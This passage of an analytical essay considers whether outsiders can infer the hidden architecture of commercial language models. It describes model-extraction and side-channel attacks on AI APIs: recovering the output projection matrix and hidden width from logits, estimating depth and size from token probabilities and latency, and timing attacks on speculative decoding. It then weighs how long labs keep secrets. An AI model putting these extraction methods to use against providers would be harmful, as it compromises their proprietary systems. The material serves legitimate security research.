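Users can measure some properties of a network without the company's help. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector *x* by a matrix *W* to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wx$$

If *x* has only two numbers, every possible list of scores lies on a single plane, even when the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. An outsider can work out the length of *x*, which is the network's width, by collecting scores for many prompts and counting the independent directions among them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Extracting the whole of *W* for ada and babbage cost under $20.

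Most providers have since restricted the scores that users can see. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can still roughly estimate a model's width, depth and parameter count from the probability of each generated token and the delay before the first one. On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%. In practice, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens.

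None of this would show whether a model is a transformer. A Mamba model can end with the same multiplication, so measuring its width would not distinguish it from a transformer. The estimates of depth and size assume a stack of transformer layers and would probably be wrong for another design. Still, Ellis and colleagues cite a separate method, by Li, that estimates a model's total size from how many obscure facts it can state correctly. Researchers could combine that estimate with the model's speed to repeat Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4 without a leak.

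How a model's speed changes with text length is a more direct test of whether it uses attention. A model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B reads 140 GB of parameters for each new token, plus a key–value cache of about 3 GB at 10,000 tokens and 328 GB at a million. If reading memory limits the speed and the model serves one user at a time, each token takes 3.3 times as long at a million tokens as at 10,000. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers would lower that ratio to 1.6, and replacing all of them would bring it close to 1.

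A flat curve would tell a tester something, but sparse attention could also produce one, as could moving long requests to faster hardware. Carlini and Nasr (2024) found in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that response times also depend on content, because techniques that speed up generation, such as drafting several tokens ahead, work better on some text than on other text. On ChatGPT and Claude, the differences were large enough to tell some messages apart. This could expose the speed-up technique, but it makes the effect of length harder to isolate. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that timing and traffic patterns identify the whole serving system, and that later training can change those patterns while the architecture stays the same.

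Price is an even less reliable sign of architecture, because a company can sell at a loss or keep the savings from a more efficient design. Memory tests could reveal a model without attention, which should miss some details when asked to recall hundreds from a million-token text. A hybrid would probably pass, because its remaining attention layers can retrieve the details.

### Early research, components and finished systems

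Some kinds of lab secrets are much more likely to stay hidden than others. The values of *h* below are rough judgements based on the cases above, raised somewhat to allow for secrets that never came out.

| What the lab might be hiding | Chance of staying hidden | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A promising result in early research, for a year | 90% | 9% |
| An unusual component in a released model, for a year | 70% | 7% |
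| A finished rival system, for six months | 80% | 8% |
| A finished rival system, for two years | 20% | 2% |

Silence about early research is almost worthless as evidence, because a small experiment needs few people and chips, gives users nothing to test, and may be under embargo. Job advertisements show that the labs do such research, so the only open question is whether any of it has worked.

Components leak more easily because many engineers have to train and serve the model. Press reports exposed both GPT-4's mixture of experts and Astra's apparent loop. But those were striking changes to famous models, and newspapers would be less interested in a different ratio of layers. A prior of 10% is also too low for a hybrid, because Moonshot and Alibaba have published hybrids that work. With a prior of 40%, a year of silence lowers the estimate only to 32%.

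A finished rival system would be much harder to hide for long, because so many employees would know about the training run. The lab would also give up revenue for as long as it sold a worse model, unless it valued the system more for its own research. Two years of silence is therefore fairly strong evidence against a two-year-old system, even if *h* were 40%, which gives 4%. The silence is hardly any evidence against a system finished this autumn, since GPT-4 was already about seven months old when the public first used it.
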